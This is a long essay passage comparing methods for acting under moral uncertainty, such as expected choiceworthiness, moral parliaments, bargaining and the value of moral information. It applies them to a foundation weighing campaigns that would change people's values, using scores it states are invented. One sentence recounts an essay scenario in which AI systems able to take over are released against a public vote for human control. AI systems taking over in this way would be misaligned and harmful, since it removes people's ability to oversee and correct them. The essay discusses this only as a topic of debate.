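Representatives can also trade influence over one decision for influence over another. In Lloyd's example, a person has 100 units of a resource to spend today and another 100 tomorrow. She gives equal credence to two theories. The first values one of today's options very highly, and the second values one of tomorrow's just as highly. If each theory's representative spends half the units each day, both theories score 750. If the first representative controls all of today's units and the second controls all of tomorrow's, both theories score 1,100.

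The person's credences may change before the second payment arrives. If she largely abandons a theory, Lloyd thinks it should lose most of its claim on her later money, whatever contract its representative made, because otherwise her old opinions would control what she does now. But this makes long-term bargains less reliable, especially for a foundation that funds moral reflection and expects to change its mind.

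Plant describes a similar trade about food. Someone has 40% credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in one that permits it. The second theory's representative could agree to a meatless meal in return for something it cares about more, such as extra charity work later. It could instead use its majority to insist on meat, but it would then have trouble getting cooperation when it needed it. Such trades make the marketplace sensitive to stakes without comparing them across theories, because each representative weighs the meal only against other things its own theory values.

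### Choices that can't be divided

Many decisions don't involve a divisible resource. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. The winning theory determines the decision. The theories' representatives can make contracts before the draw, much as delegates do under proportional chances voting.

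In one example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts a canary as much as a giraffe, while a view like Shelly Kagan's counts it a quarter as much. The person deciding how to respond thinks the two views are equally likely.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
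| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Lottery without a deal | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft lets some animals of each species survive and is better than the lottery on both views, so the representatives agree to it. A crude proportional rule would treat the bricks like a charity budget and give half to each shaft, which would partly block both and kill all the animals.

Sometimes no contract is possible. For example, someone might have 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest two ways to decide in such cases. The person could actually hold the lottery, which would mean a 10% chance of killing the man, or simply choose the option most likely to win it. One of the three researchers finds a real lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. If the foundation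 could fund only one intervention, the second method would select reflection, as the parliament did.

### How the marketplace limits fanaticism

Under MEC, even slight credence in a religion could oblige a donor to fund missionaries instead of bed nets if, according to that religion, saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. In the marketplace, a theory with a credence of 0.001 controls a thousandth of the money, however high the stakes are under that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that multiplying a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the Nash solution either.

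Plant defends treating long shots that depend on moral uncertainty differently from those that depend on empirical uncertainty. He compares two alternatives to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is converting someone to a religion that he gives a one-in-a-million probability of being true. If it is true, the conversion is as good as saving a billion lives. He thinks it reasonable to take the first gamble but not the second, whereas MEC treats them alike.

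The two approaches disagree mainly about whether to treat doubt about whether something has value like doubt about whether it will happen. If Plant is right, the two kinds of doubt deserve different responses. But people can't always tell them apart, as with Sophie's doubt about eating chickens. The religious case is also hard to classify, since whether souls exist and go to hell sounds more like a question of fact than one of moral theory.

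The marketplace also limits how much morality can demand. Someone with 10% credence in Singer's demanding view of charity would give roughly 10% of her money on its behalf. If common-sense morality permits her to give or keep the rest, the marketplace does too.

### When theories spend against each other

Jane's two charities don't interfere with each other. Soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of what makes the split attractive. In another of their cases, she is equally torn between total utilitarianism and antinatalism. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the two theories' scores are

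CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m
CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends its half of the budget on its own favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both theories score 0. Bed nets would give both theories a score of 3, so the representatives agree to spend the whole budget on bed nets.

Plant warns that such a deal may fail if one side is much richer. A theory with £1,000 might prefer to pursue its own goal and let an opponent with £1 slightly counteract it. In Jane's case, once her credence in one theory passes 65%, its representative does better by spending its share on its own goal than by agreeing to put everything into bed nets. But the two sides can still make a smaller deal, in which each moves the same amount from its own goal to bed nets. This leaves the net effect on births unchanged and prevents some malaria. Exact opponents with a cause in common can therefore always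 gain from such a deal, as long as returns are constant.

The foundation's theories are not exactly opposed, and no truce is possible between them. The scores below assume that each representative spends its own share.

| Spending | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on the doctrine | 30 | −18 | −1.2 |
| 20% on wider concern | 4 | 6 | −0.4 |
| 50% on reflection | 15 | 5 | 3 |
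| Total | 49 | −7 | 1.4 |

The totals match the random dictator's expected scores because, with constant returns, 30% of the budget is worth as much as a 30% chance of all of it. The suffering-focused theory ends up worse off than if the foundation had spent nothing, because its own spending and the money for reflection raise its score by 11 points, but the doctrine lowers it by 18.

Its representative would like to change this, but no reallocation benefits one theory without harming another. Multiplying the total utilitarian scores by 38, the suffering-focused scores by 33 and the human-centred scores by 35 gives every intervention the same total across the theories, 1,680. Moving money between interventions can't change that total, so if one theory gains, another must lose. Leaving money unspent only lowers the total. The 50/30/20 split therefore stands. Spending everything on reflection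 would be better on two of the three theories, but the total utilitarian representative would refuse because its score would fall from 49 to 30.

A better proposal could break the deadlock. The debating programme described earlier scores 40, 25 and 5. With it available, the Nash solution would put about 77% of the budget into the programme and the rest into the doctrine. All three theories would gain, with scores of about 54, 6 and 3. A funder who expects its theories to clash can do more by looking for proposals like this than by refining the bargaining formula.

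Proportional giving is much less attractive for value-shaping interventions than for ordinary charity. A campaign to change a society's values often works against people who hold other values, so giving each theory its own campaign budget can fund campaigns that work against each other. In Jane's case both sides waste their money, while in the foundation's case the harm falls mainly on one theory, which has too little to offer in return for restraint.

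Property rights needn't include a right to do this. Lloyd compares moral trade to a person who knows embarrassing secrets about someone else. The victim has to pay for silence if the law permits gossip, but not if the law counts the gossip as defamation. The foundation could similarly rule that no theory may use its share to lower another theory's score below its score for no intervention. If the other two representatives spent their shares as before, the total utilitarian representative would do best to put about 22% of the whole budget into the doctrine and 8% into wider concern to offset the harm. The suffering-focused theory would then score 0 instead of −7, and the total utilitarian theory about 43 instead of 49. But the staff would have to decide that theories have a right to this protection before bargaining starts, because the negotiators need to know their rights in order to bargain.

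## Running one problem through several methods

The foundation's example is small enough to work through by hand, but real funders have more options and more theories. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, a website that scores charitable projects by a range of moral outlooks and combines the scores using whichever rule the user picks.

### How the tool scores projects

The tool calls these outlooks worldviews and defines each by a set of weights in five categories: which beings count, whether it matters if they exist yet, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, what makes things go well, and how much risk is acceptable. A weight of 1 means full importance and 0 means none. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. It values justice and equity but not pleasure, puts averting harm far ahead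 of creating good, and is highly averse to risk.

For each project, the user enters how its benefits divide within each category, such as 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. The user also enters the project's scale, which is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded and someone fully valued all its effects. A worldview's score for the project is then

score = scale × Π (Σ share × weight)

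The sum is over the entries within a category, and the product is over the categories. The adjustment for risk works differently and uses the project's chances of failing, backfiring or doing unusually well. Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, its benefits divide 90 to 10 as above, and half of them go to beings who don't exist yet. Under a worldview that gives birds and mammals a weight of 0.5, future beings 0 and everything else 1, the project's value is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 475, before any adjustment for risk.

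Scale separates the factual question of what a project does from the moral question of how much that is worth. A shrimp charity can have an enormous scale and still score 0 for someone who thinks shrimp don't matter.

This design also fixes the exchange rate between theories. Every worldview multiplies the same scale by weights that normally run from 0 to 1, so a point is worth the same in each. A worldview that gives weight to few things, like the Kantian one, gives most projects low scores and so has little influence on a plain average. None of the five categories covers the means a project uses, so a campaign that deceived people would score the same as one that argued openly and had the same effects.

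The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects, ranging from global health and the arts to protecting the long-term future. Users give each worldview a number of delegates and choose an allocation rule. The available rules are My Favourite Theory, MEC, approval voting, the Borda rule, ranked-choice voting, Nash bargaining, the moral marketplace, and maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score across worldviews is highest.

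### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with another form of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), and the rest with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values only reducing suffering.

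The modelled parliament gave two-thirds of its seats to utilitarians. A quarter of these were negative utilitarians, and most of the rest counted present and future beings equally. The remaining third of the seats went to members with worldviews further from standard utilitarianism, including many egalitarians, who stood in for people mainly concerned with the treatment of animals. The seats roughly reflect how many people hold each view, not how likely it is to be true.

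The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic-risk projects |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A broad spread, with little for standard global health projects |
| Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

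My Favourite Theory followed only the most common kind of utilitarianism, which favoured large projects even if most of the beneficiaries were in the future. MEC favoured shrimp and AI because the stakes in each are very high on some worldviews. In ranked-choice voting, the delegates vote on projects rather than budgets, so one project always gets the whole budget. The calculations assumed diminishing returns, which encourage splitting the budget, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

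### A tenfold change in one estimate

One of the nine projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to human survival to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of the shrimp project. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it still did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied its scale by ten, the fund did well under MEC and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting.

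The Nash result changed because a tenfold rise in one project's scale makes that project better relative to the others on every worldview in which the future matters. The Nash rule ignores the units of each theory's scores, but this rise isn't a change of units. Approval voting changed less because it depends on how many worldviews rank a project as good enough, and in some of them future people don't matter at all. On those worldviews, the project's score stays the same however valuable the future turns out to be.

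This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the scale depends on how long civilisation would last after surviving the threat, how well people would live, and how much of the credit belongs to the fund. If its scale were set high enough, even an arts charity would rank first under almost every worldview. Rethink Priorities concludes that, given the moral views common among effective altruists, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones.

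### The tool's limits and its successors

The team chose default scales that made each worldview's ranking of the projects look intuitive, so those rankings aren't evidence that the scores are right. Team members also spent many hours discussing the settings and struggled to agree. Deontological views fit the tool especially badly, because they may care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value an act produces. Deontological delegates might also behave differently in a parliament.

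A further problem for ranking value-shaping interventions is that most of the projects aim to help people or animals directly. The Cassandra Fund tries to change public opinion, but mainly about how dangerous the world is.

A later version comes closer. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* compares five ways to expand effective altruism: AI safety videos, advertisements for a giving pledge, university groups, fellowships in AI safety, and work with the press. The delegates represent four strategies, one favouring a mass movement, two favouring a smaller and more committed membership, and one favouring appeals to mainstream philanthropists.

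These projects spread values, but the delegates agree that the movement's values are good and disagree about how to build it. None of them represents a moral theory on which the movement's growth would be harmful, whereas the doctrine is harmful on the suffering-focused view. The model also assumes that the five projects have similar scales. Rethink Priorities calls that assumption unrealistic, reports that the results are sensitive to it, and does not endorse those results.

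In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among existing charitable funds using a model with 14 worldviews. That model doesn't rank value changes either, and it leaves out research that might reduce moral uncertainty. But users of the parliament tool can replace its worldviews, projects and categories through a spreadsheet, so a foundation could build a version that ranks value changes.

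### The foundation's results side by side

The table below lists the foundation's four original options from best to worst under each method, using the original three theories. Where a method divides the budget, the table gives the shares.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| MEC, points counted equally | Doctrine, reflection, wider concern, no intervention |
| MEC, human-centred theory treated as utilitarianism for humans | Doctrine, wider concern, reflection, no intervention |
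| MEC with equal range or variance; Buchak's cautious rule; Borda rule | Reflection, wider concern, no intervention, doctrine |
| My Favourite Theory; maximin | Reflection, no intervention, wider concern, doctrine |
| My Favourite Option; parliament without deals; ranked-choice voting | Reflection, doctrine, wider concern, no intervention |
| Approval of anything better than no intervention | Reflection, wider concern, doctrine, no intervention |
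| Nash bargaining, default of no intervention | All to reflection |
| Marketplace; Nash bargaining, random-dictator default | 50% reflection, 30% doctrine, 20% wider concern |

Most of the methods choose reflection, but tallying their choices is a poor way to decide, because many of them depend on the same feature of the example. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the parliament all choose reflection because the human-centred theory has half the credence. If that theory and total utilitarianism swapped credences, all three would choose the doctrine. The Borda rule would still choose reflection, which every theory ranks first or second.

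### Reporting a ranking

A funder who publishes only the winning option hides how easily another could have won. Changing the inputs one at a time and reporting the values at which a different option comes first is more informative. The results below are for the foundation's calculation under MEC, starting with points counted equally.

| Input | Which intervention comes first |
|---|---|
| Credence in the suffering-focused theory (now 20%) | Doctrine below 22%, reflection from 22% to 30%, wider concern above 30% |
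| Worth of a suffering-focused point (now 1) | Doctrine below 1.14, reflection from 1.14 to 1.75, wider concern above 1.75 |
| Worth of a human-centred point (now 1) | Doctrine below 1.4, reflection above 1.4 |
| Doctrine's total utilitarian score (now 100) | Reflection below 93, doctrine above 93 |
| Removing one theory | Reflection and wider concern tie without total utilitarianism; doctrine wins without either of the others |
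| Adding the digital-minds theory | Wider concern once its credence passes about 1 in 14,000 |

In the first row, the other two theories keep their relative credences. The staff could hardly claim to know that their credence in the suffering-focused theory should be 20% rather than 25%, so the doctrine's first place means little. A 7% drop in the doctrine's total utilitarian score would also be enough to change the ranking, putting reflection first, and forecasts of a campaign's long-term effects are far less precise than that.

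The staff should also change several inputs together. If their credence in the suffering-focused theory is 21% and a human-centred point is worth 1.25, reflection wins, although neither change is enough alone. They should try each plausible default for the bargaining methods and vary the list of interventions. A new proposal such as the debating programme can beat all the others, and an inferior one can change which of the others wins. For every input, the staff should state the range they consider reasonable, so readers can see whether a switch point falls inside it.

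These tests can also show which guesses deserve more work. The Cross-Cause Fund's model reduced the cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40% because AI might disrupt that work. The figure came from informal conversations and one person's judgement. According to Rethink Priorities, raising the reduction to 90% would barely change the share for animal welfare. The weight given to effects more than 500 years away matters much more, because on a single worldview, almost any weight above zero greatly raises the scores of projects that reduce catastrophic risk.

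### Uncertainty about the methods themselves

The staff may also be unsure which method is right. They could give each method a weight and take the weighted average of the recommended budgets, as the Cross-Cause Fund does with nine methods. If they give 40% to MEC with points counted equally, 30% to the Borda rule and 30% to the marketplace, the doctrine gets 49% of the money, reflection 45% and wider concern 6%. Averaging budgets avoids the problem of units, since every method divides the same money. But the staff have to choose the weights, and could be just as unsure about those.

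This looks like the start of an infinite regress. People who are unsure about moral theories use a rule such as MEC. If they are also unsure about that rule, they seem to need another to choose between rules, and so on. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* argues that the regress is a serious threat if a rule applies only to people who believe it, because someone with doubts at every level could then never reach a rational decision. The paper concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it, even if they have good reasons to reject it.

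Brian Weatherson, who holds that people should do what the true moral theory requires, would stop the regress at the first level. Tarsney illustrates a drawback of this view with someone who has compelling arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is almost certainly seriously wrong. On Weatherson's view, if eating it is in fact permissible and slightly better for her than any other diet, she ought to eat it despite those arguments.

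Tarsney prefers to stop one level up, with the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. The principle applies even to someone who doubts it, though what she should do still depends on her moral beliefs. This answers the charge that the project is hopeless. But the foundation can't use the principle to choose between MEC and a vote, because people can disagree about which is the proper response to uncertain beliefs.

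The purpose of the decision might help determine which method to use. In a question-and-answer session by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, who developed the parliament tool, one member of the team said the choice of method depends on what kind of community people want to be and whether democratic ideals should govern their decisions. That is a good reason for a foundation to use a vote or a marketplace when its staff hold different moral views. It is a weaker reason for one person torn between theories, since theories, unlike staff, have no right to a say.

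Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, doubts that anyone has enough evidence to be confident in one method. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, tried several sets of credences in the parliament tool. He found that, under the same moral and factual assumptions, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risk, depending on the method. In one test with only consequentialist theories, adding a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest-control practices, changed the Borda results substantially and the others slightly.

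Davis thinks the arguments for each method mostly weigh one unintuitive result against another. One person considers fanaticism a fatal flaw in MEC, while another accepts it in exchange for a simple theory. He compares this to a decades-long dispute among biologists over ten accounts of how life began, with little hope of decisive evidence. In that dispute, he thinks an outsider shouldn't give any account much more than a 10% chance, and even a biologist shouldn't go much above 20%. He adds that effective altruists rarely trust a single randomised trial, and that a persuasive philosophical argument for MEC is weaker evidence than such a trial.

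The methods also leave many details open, such as the threshold in approval voting and how readily each theory's representative will compromise in a bargain. So even someone certain that one of these methods is right could be unsure what it recommends.

Davis's argument might seem to undermine itself because it is philosophical, but he replies that he rejects only high confidence based on philosophical arguments that few people have examined for long. That is reasonable, but he may underrate some of the evidence. Gustafsson's objection, that a method can be worse in expectation on every theory, counts against the Borda rule and equal variance as well as My Favourite Theory. The objection doesn't depend on preferring one theory's intuitions to another's, although a defender of these methods could still prefer that flaw to an arbitrary exchange rate.

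Davis treats the uncertainty as a reason to diversify but leaves the full argument for later. Diversifying across value-shaping interventions still favors some moral views over others. Under the suffering-focused view, for example, the 50/30/20 split is worse than spending nothing. Staff who choose the split are also relying on a contested method.

The best reply to Davis is that people can be confident in a comparison without being confident in any method. Someone who gives each of ten methods a 10% chance of being right can still be sure of whatever all ten imply. Reflection is better than no intervention on all three of the foundation's theories, so it ranks higher under every method in the summary table that ranks the options. Davis accepts a similar point about charities that pursue the same goal as others but less efficiently. But two versions of MEC in that table rank the doctrine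 above reflection, so the staff's confidence that reflection is better than the doctrine can't exceed their confidence that both versions are wrong.

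## Which value changes hold up across theories and methods

Reflection is better than no intervention on all three of the foundation's theories, but only because of the scores the staff invented. A funder can assess whether a real value change would do as well by checking whether plausible theories agree that it is better than doing nothing, whether it keeps its rank under a different scale or method, and how much harm it would do if the theory that most favours it is false.

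If an option is better than doing nothing under every theory, its weighted average is above zero however the staff rescale each theory's scores. The staff can therefore prefer it to doing nothing without choosing an exchange rate between theories, though another option may still be a better use of the money.

Suppose the foundation considers two more proposals at the same cost. One is a campaign against cruelty, which here means inflicting severe suffering deliberately or carelessly. The other promotes tolerance and trade by encouraging groups with different values to let each other live by those values and to bargain with each other. Their scores, like the others in the table, are made up to show how the methods work.

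| Intervention | Total utilitarian (0.3) | Suffering-focused (0.2) | Human-centred (0.5) | Average, points counted equally | Average, equal range | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 30 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| Tolerance and trade | 25 | 15 | 4 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| Reduced cruelty | 12 | 25 | 3 | 10.1 | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| Wider concern | 20 | 30 | −2 | 11 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
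| One doctrine | 100 | −60 | −4 | 16 | −0.03 | 1.5 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neither new proposal ranks first on any theory, so neither can win under My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option. The marketplace doesn't fund them either, and the 50/30/20 split stays the same, because moving money to them would always make the outcome worse according to at least one theory.

### Wider moral concern

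Anthis and Paez say that a community's moral circle has expanded when it gives more consideration to entities that used to get less than full consideration. This definition doesn't imply that the change is good, so someone can agree that the circle has expanded and think that was a mistake. They argue for expansion on the grounds that all sentient beings matter at least somewhat and that people now consider the interests of only some of them. A Kantian could accept both claims, as could someone who thinks that humans matter more than other animals.

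They also consider the danger of expanding moral concern too far. A community with limited resources might care only about individuals with some property, P, then come to believe that P is unnecessary for moral concern and share its resources among a much larger group. This would leave the original members much worse off, and if the old belief was right, the community would have seriously wronged them.

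Anthis and Paez reply that people should expand the moral circle only when the right procedure for moral uncertainty recommends it, which for comparable theories is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). They think this procedure recommends including all sentient beings, but they don't calculate any scores, and the result depends on how much the circle's original members would lose. They add that people have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them.

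This historical argument is weakened by the fact that people judge the past by their current values. Forethought points out that values have, by definition, moved towards modern ones, so modern people will tend to see the trend as progress. Anthis and Paez themselves note that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. If that earlier concern was misplaced, people included too much in their moral circle for a very long time. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, accepts that shrinking the circle can sometimes be progress.

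Ruiz also separates the circle's width, which is who counts, from its depth, which is how much each one counts. Peter Singer gives everyone's comparable interests equal weight, so his circle is a cylinder. Shelly Kagan gives less weight to beings such as animals, so his is more like a cone, though both circles can contain the same beings. Someone with a human-centred outlook might accept a wide but shallow circle, in which people avoid hurting animals when this takes little sacrifice, but reject a deep one. The foundation's score of −2 for wider concern therefore depends on which kind of concern the campaign would spread.

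Disagreement about AI systems involves both dimensions. A September 2026 AI Frontiers essay rejects only fully impartial concern for AIs and objects mainly to depth. In one of its scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarians who think AIs would make better decisions release systems that can take over. The essay proposes weighting concern by closeness, but many people feel closer to those of their own sex, race or nation, so the principle might justify discrimination that most people now reject.

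In an October 2026 speech, Leo XIV objected to including machines at all, on the grounds that they don't feel joy or pain. He also asked that the benefits of AI go especially to those most in need, which fits badly with spending resources on the machines themselves. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) likewise calls AI systems "internally hollow" and predicts that treating them as conscious would rupture existing political and ethical frameworks. Degroot's *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as AI with humanity's.

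Some of this dispute is factual, and the staff should account for that part in the scores. Suppose a campaign for concern about AIs would gain 40 points on the total utilitarian view if AIs are sentient and lose 5 if they aren't. Its expected score on that view is positive if the probability of sentience is above 5/45, or about 11%. On the human-centred view, the campaign takes resources from people either way, so no evidence about sentience would make its score positive.

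Campaigning only for animals may not let the foundation avoid the dispute. Anthis and Paez recommend concern for farmed animals partly because it could lead to concern for very different beings in the future. They suggest, for instance, that legal personhood for a few animals could make it easier to win the same status for artificial minds. If they are right, anyone who fears legal rights for AIs has a reason to oppose the animal campaign too.

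The evidence for such a gateway is suggestive. Anthis and Paez cite William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery and helped found an animal protection society. They also cite studies in which people who are more prejudiced against other human groups tend to give animals less weight. Those studies show that the attitudes are correlated, not that changing one changes the other. Attitudes also don't always change behaviour. Anthis and Paez report that about 87% of US adults think farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5% to 6% since 1999.

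Changing the scale used to compare moral theories affects the case for wider moral concern, even when people agree on the facts. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a man choosing dinner. Ordinary morality gives an animal's welfare a ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's, while a rival theory weights them equally. The rival theory might raise the animal's value to the human's level or lower the human's value to the animal's.

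| Dinner | Ordinary morality | Rival that raises animals | Rival that lowers humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If the rival view raises the value of animals, Harry should choose the vegetarian meal once his credence in it passes about 0.9%. If it instead lowers the value of humans, he should choose chicken until his credence in it reaches about 99%. MacAskill and colleagues think both comparisons are permissible and that people can have some credence in each.

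In the foundation's table, wider concern does best under methods that give weight to high stakes for neglected beings, such as MEC with the digital-minds theory included. When the theories' scores are scaled to equal ranges, it scores almost the same as doing nothing, because its −2 in the human-centred column is a fifth of that column's range.

### Moral reflection and the value of moral information

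People often defend reflection on the grounds that it helps them find out what is right. MacAskill and colleagues show how to put a number on that benefit. The value of learning the true theory is the expected score of a choice made with that knowledge, minus the expected score of a choice made without it:

Value = Σ P(Tᵢ) · max CWᵢ − max EC

Here max CWᵢ is the best score available on theory Tᵢ, and max EC is the highest credence-weighted average.

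The foundation can apply this to its range-normalised scores. If it learned that total utilitarianism was true, it would fund the doctrine and score 1. If it learned that the suffering-focused view was true, it would fund wider concern and score 0.33. If it learned that the human-centred view was true, it would fund reflection and score 0.6. Its expected score with this information is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.67. Without it, the best choice is reflection, with an expected score of 0.41.

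The information is therefore worth about 0.25. If returns are constant, the foundation could spend up to 38% of its budget on it and still break even. Most of the gain, 0.21, comes from the chance of learning that total utilitarianism is true. With points counted equally, the expected score rises from 16 to 39.

MacAskill and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a foundation has $10 million to spend on either bed nets or campaigns to move hens out of cages. Each $100 provides one year of healthy human life if spent on bed nets, or moves 3,800 hens out of cages if spent on the campaigns. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that helping the hens has no value, and has 1% credence that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

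On those figures, the bed nets provide 100,000 healthy years, and the hen campaigns have an expected value of 38,000, which rises to 3.8 million if the hens matter. Learning whether they matter would give her a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million healthy years, which is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million. If her budget is fixed, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it to find out.

Information about ethics is never certain, and its value falls sharply as it becomes less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that if the philosophical literature is right 90% of the time, the leader should spend up to 18.5% of her budget to learn its conclusion. At 75% reliability, the figure is 2.9%. At 70%, it is zero, because she would fund the bed nets whatever she learned.

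The foundation faces a similar threshold. Suppose an inquiry identifies the true theory with probability r and is otherwise equally likely to point to either of the other two theories.

| Reliability of the inquiry (r) | Expected score after the inquiry |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

If the inquiry is less than about 61% accurate, it is worth nothing, because the foundation would fund reflection whatever the result. This holds even if the inquiry is much better than picking a theory at random.

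These figures measure what a funder gains by learning before it chooses, whereas a campaign for public reflection has to improve other people's decisions, possibly for a long time. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the gains could be enormous, because better moral views affect everything a society goes on to do. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on the question of what people ought to do. They also list philosophers who changed history, including John Locke, John Stuart Mill, Karl Marx and Peter Singer. The list is good evidence that moral philosophy has influence but weaker evidence that the influence is good, since people who admire Locke's influence often deplore Marx's.

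Reflection could fail to deliver the calculated gain in several ways. One is that people may not converge. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people set off from the same place in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People today have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement doesn't show that they would still agree after much more.

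The problem is worse if there are no moral facts independent of what people would endorse. "The true theory" in the calculation would then mean something different for each person. Forethought notes that reflection involves choices, such as how much weight to give intuitions and simplicity, and people who choose differently may reach different conclusions. Reflection could still correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but the foundation couldn't rely on it to bring a whole society to one answer.

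People may also refuse to act on what they learn. In one of Forethought's examples, someone buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that, after ages of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. Few people would spend the money differently because of that suspicion. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, those who expect an unwelcome conclusion have a reason to avoid reflecting. Otherwise, people might accept the right conclusion and ignore it.

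People can change their minds without learning anything. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the value of further study from how often past study has changed a person's views. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes might instead be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people probably often overreact to new arguments, but answer that conformity and self-interest also make people too slow to change their minds. Both effects seem real, and it is hard to know which is larger.

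AI systems could help with reflection, since they may come to reason about ethics better than people do. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that they will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations, and so will need both the ability and the disposition to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability and worries more about the disposition. Ethical answers may also be especially hard to check. Even a capable, well-disposed adviser helps only people who want to hear its answer. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. People could use AI advisers the same way.

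Public reflection could score negatively even on the suffering-focused view if the staff overlooked a chance that it would turn most people into total utilitarians, with the same results as the doctrine campaign. On that view, reflection would lose 60 points if this happened and gain 10 otherwise, so its expected score would be negative if the chance was above one in seven. On the human-centred view, the score would stay positive until the chance reached 60%. People who treat certain religious or political beliefs as beyond question may object to open-ended reflection however likely it is to succeed.

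In the foundation's table, reflection scores fairly well on every theory and best on the one with the most credence, so most methods rank it highly. Those scores best fit programmes that leave conclusions open and protect people's ability to change course. A programme that steers people towards its organisers' opinions is closer to the doctrine campaign, even if it is labelled as reflection.

### Tolerance, trade and threats

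If reflection leaves people with different values, they may still be able to bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Trades like this, made for moral reasons, are called moral trade.

The possible gains are much larger in a future with vast resources. Suppose most people want a comfortable society of free and happy humans, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could settle the Milky Way while the minority filled every other reachable galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get a future close to the best by its own standards. Similarly, if most people cared little about digital minds, and treating them well took few resources, the few who did care could trade some of their own resources for better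 treatment.

Some groups can share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But groups with similar values can be harder to reconcile than groups with different ones. Forethought imagines two people who each want a different deity worshipped and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Each worshipper could gain more by trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship would serve both deities.

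Trade also works badly between groups that always want more resources and each have one very particular use for them. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred of this group. The rest might want more galaxies for themselves, or more monuments than a rival has. If so, altruists would start with a small share and have trouble trading for much more.

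Timing also matters, because people whose main wants take few resources to satisfy might accept generous terms now. Once they are extremely rich, they will have met those wants, and their remaining wants may have no natural limit. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the correct moral view. Majority rule can also fail, if the majority bans something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority.

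Threats could make a world with more bargaining worse than one with less. When someone credibly threatens to mistreat animals unless an opponent pays, the opponent is worse off whether they pay or refuse. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

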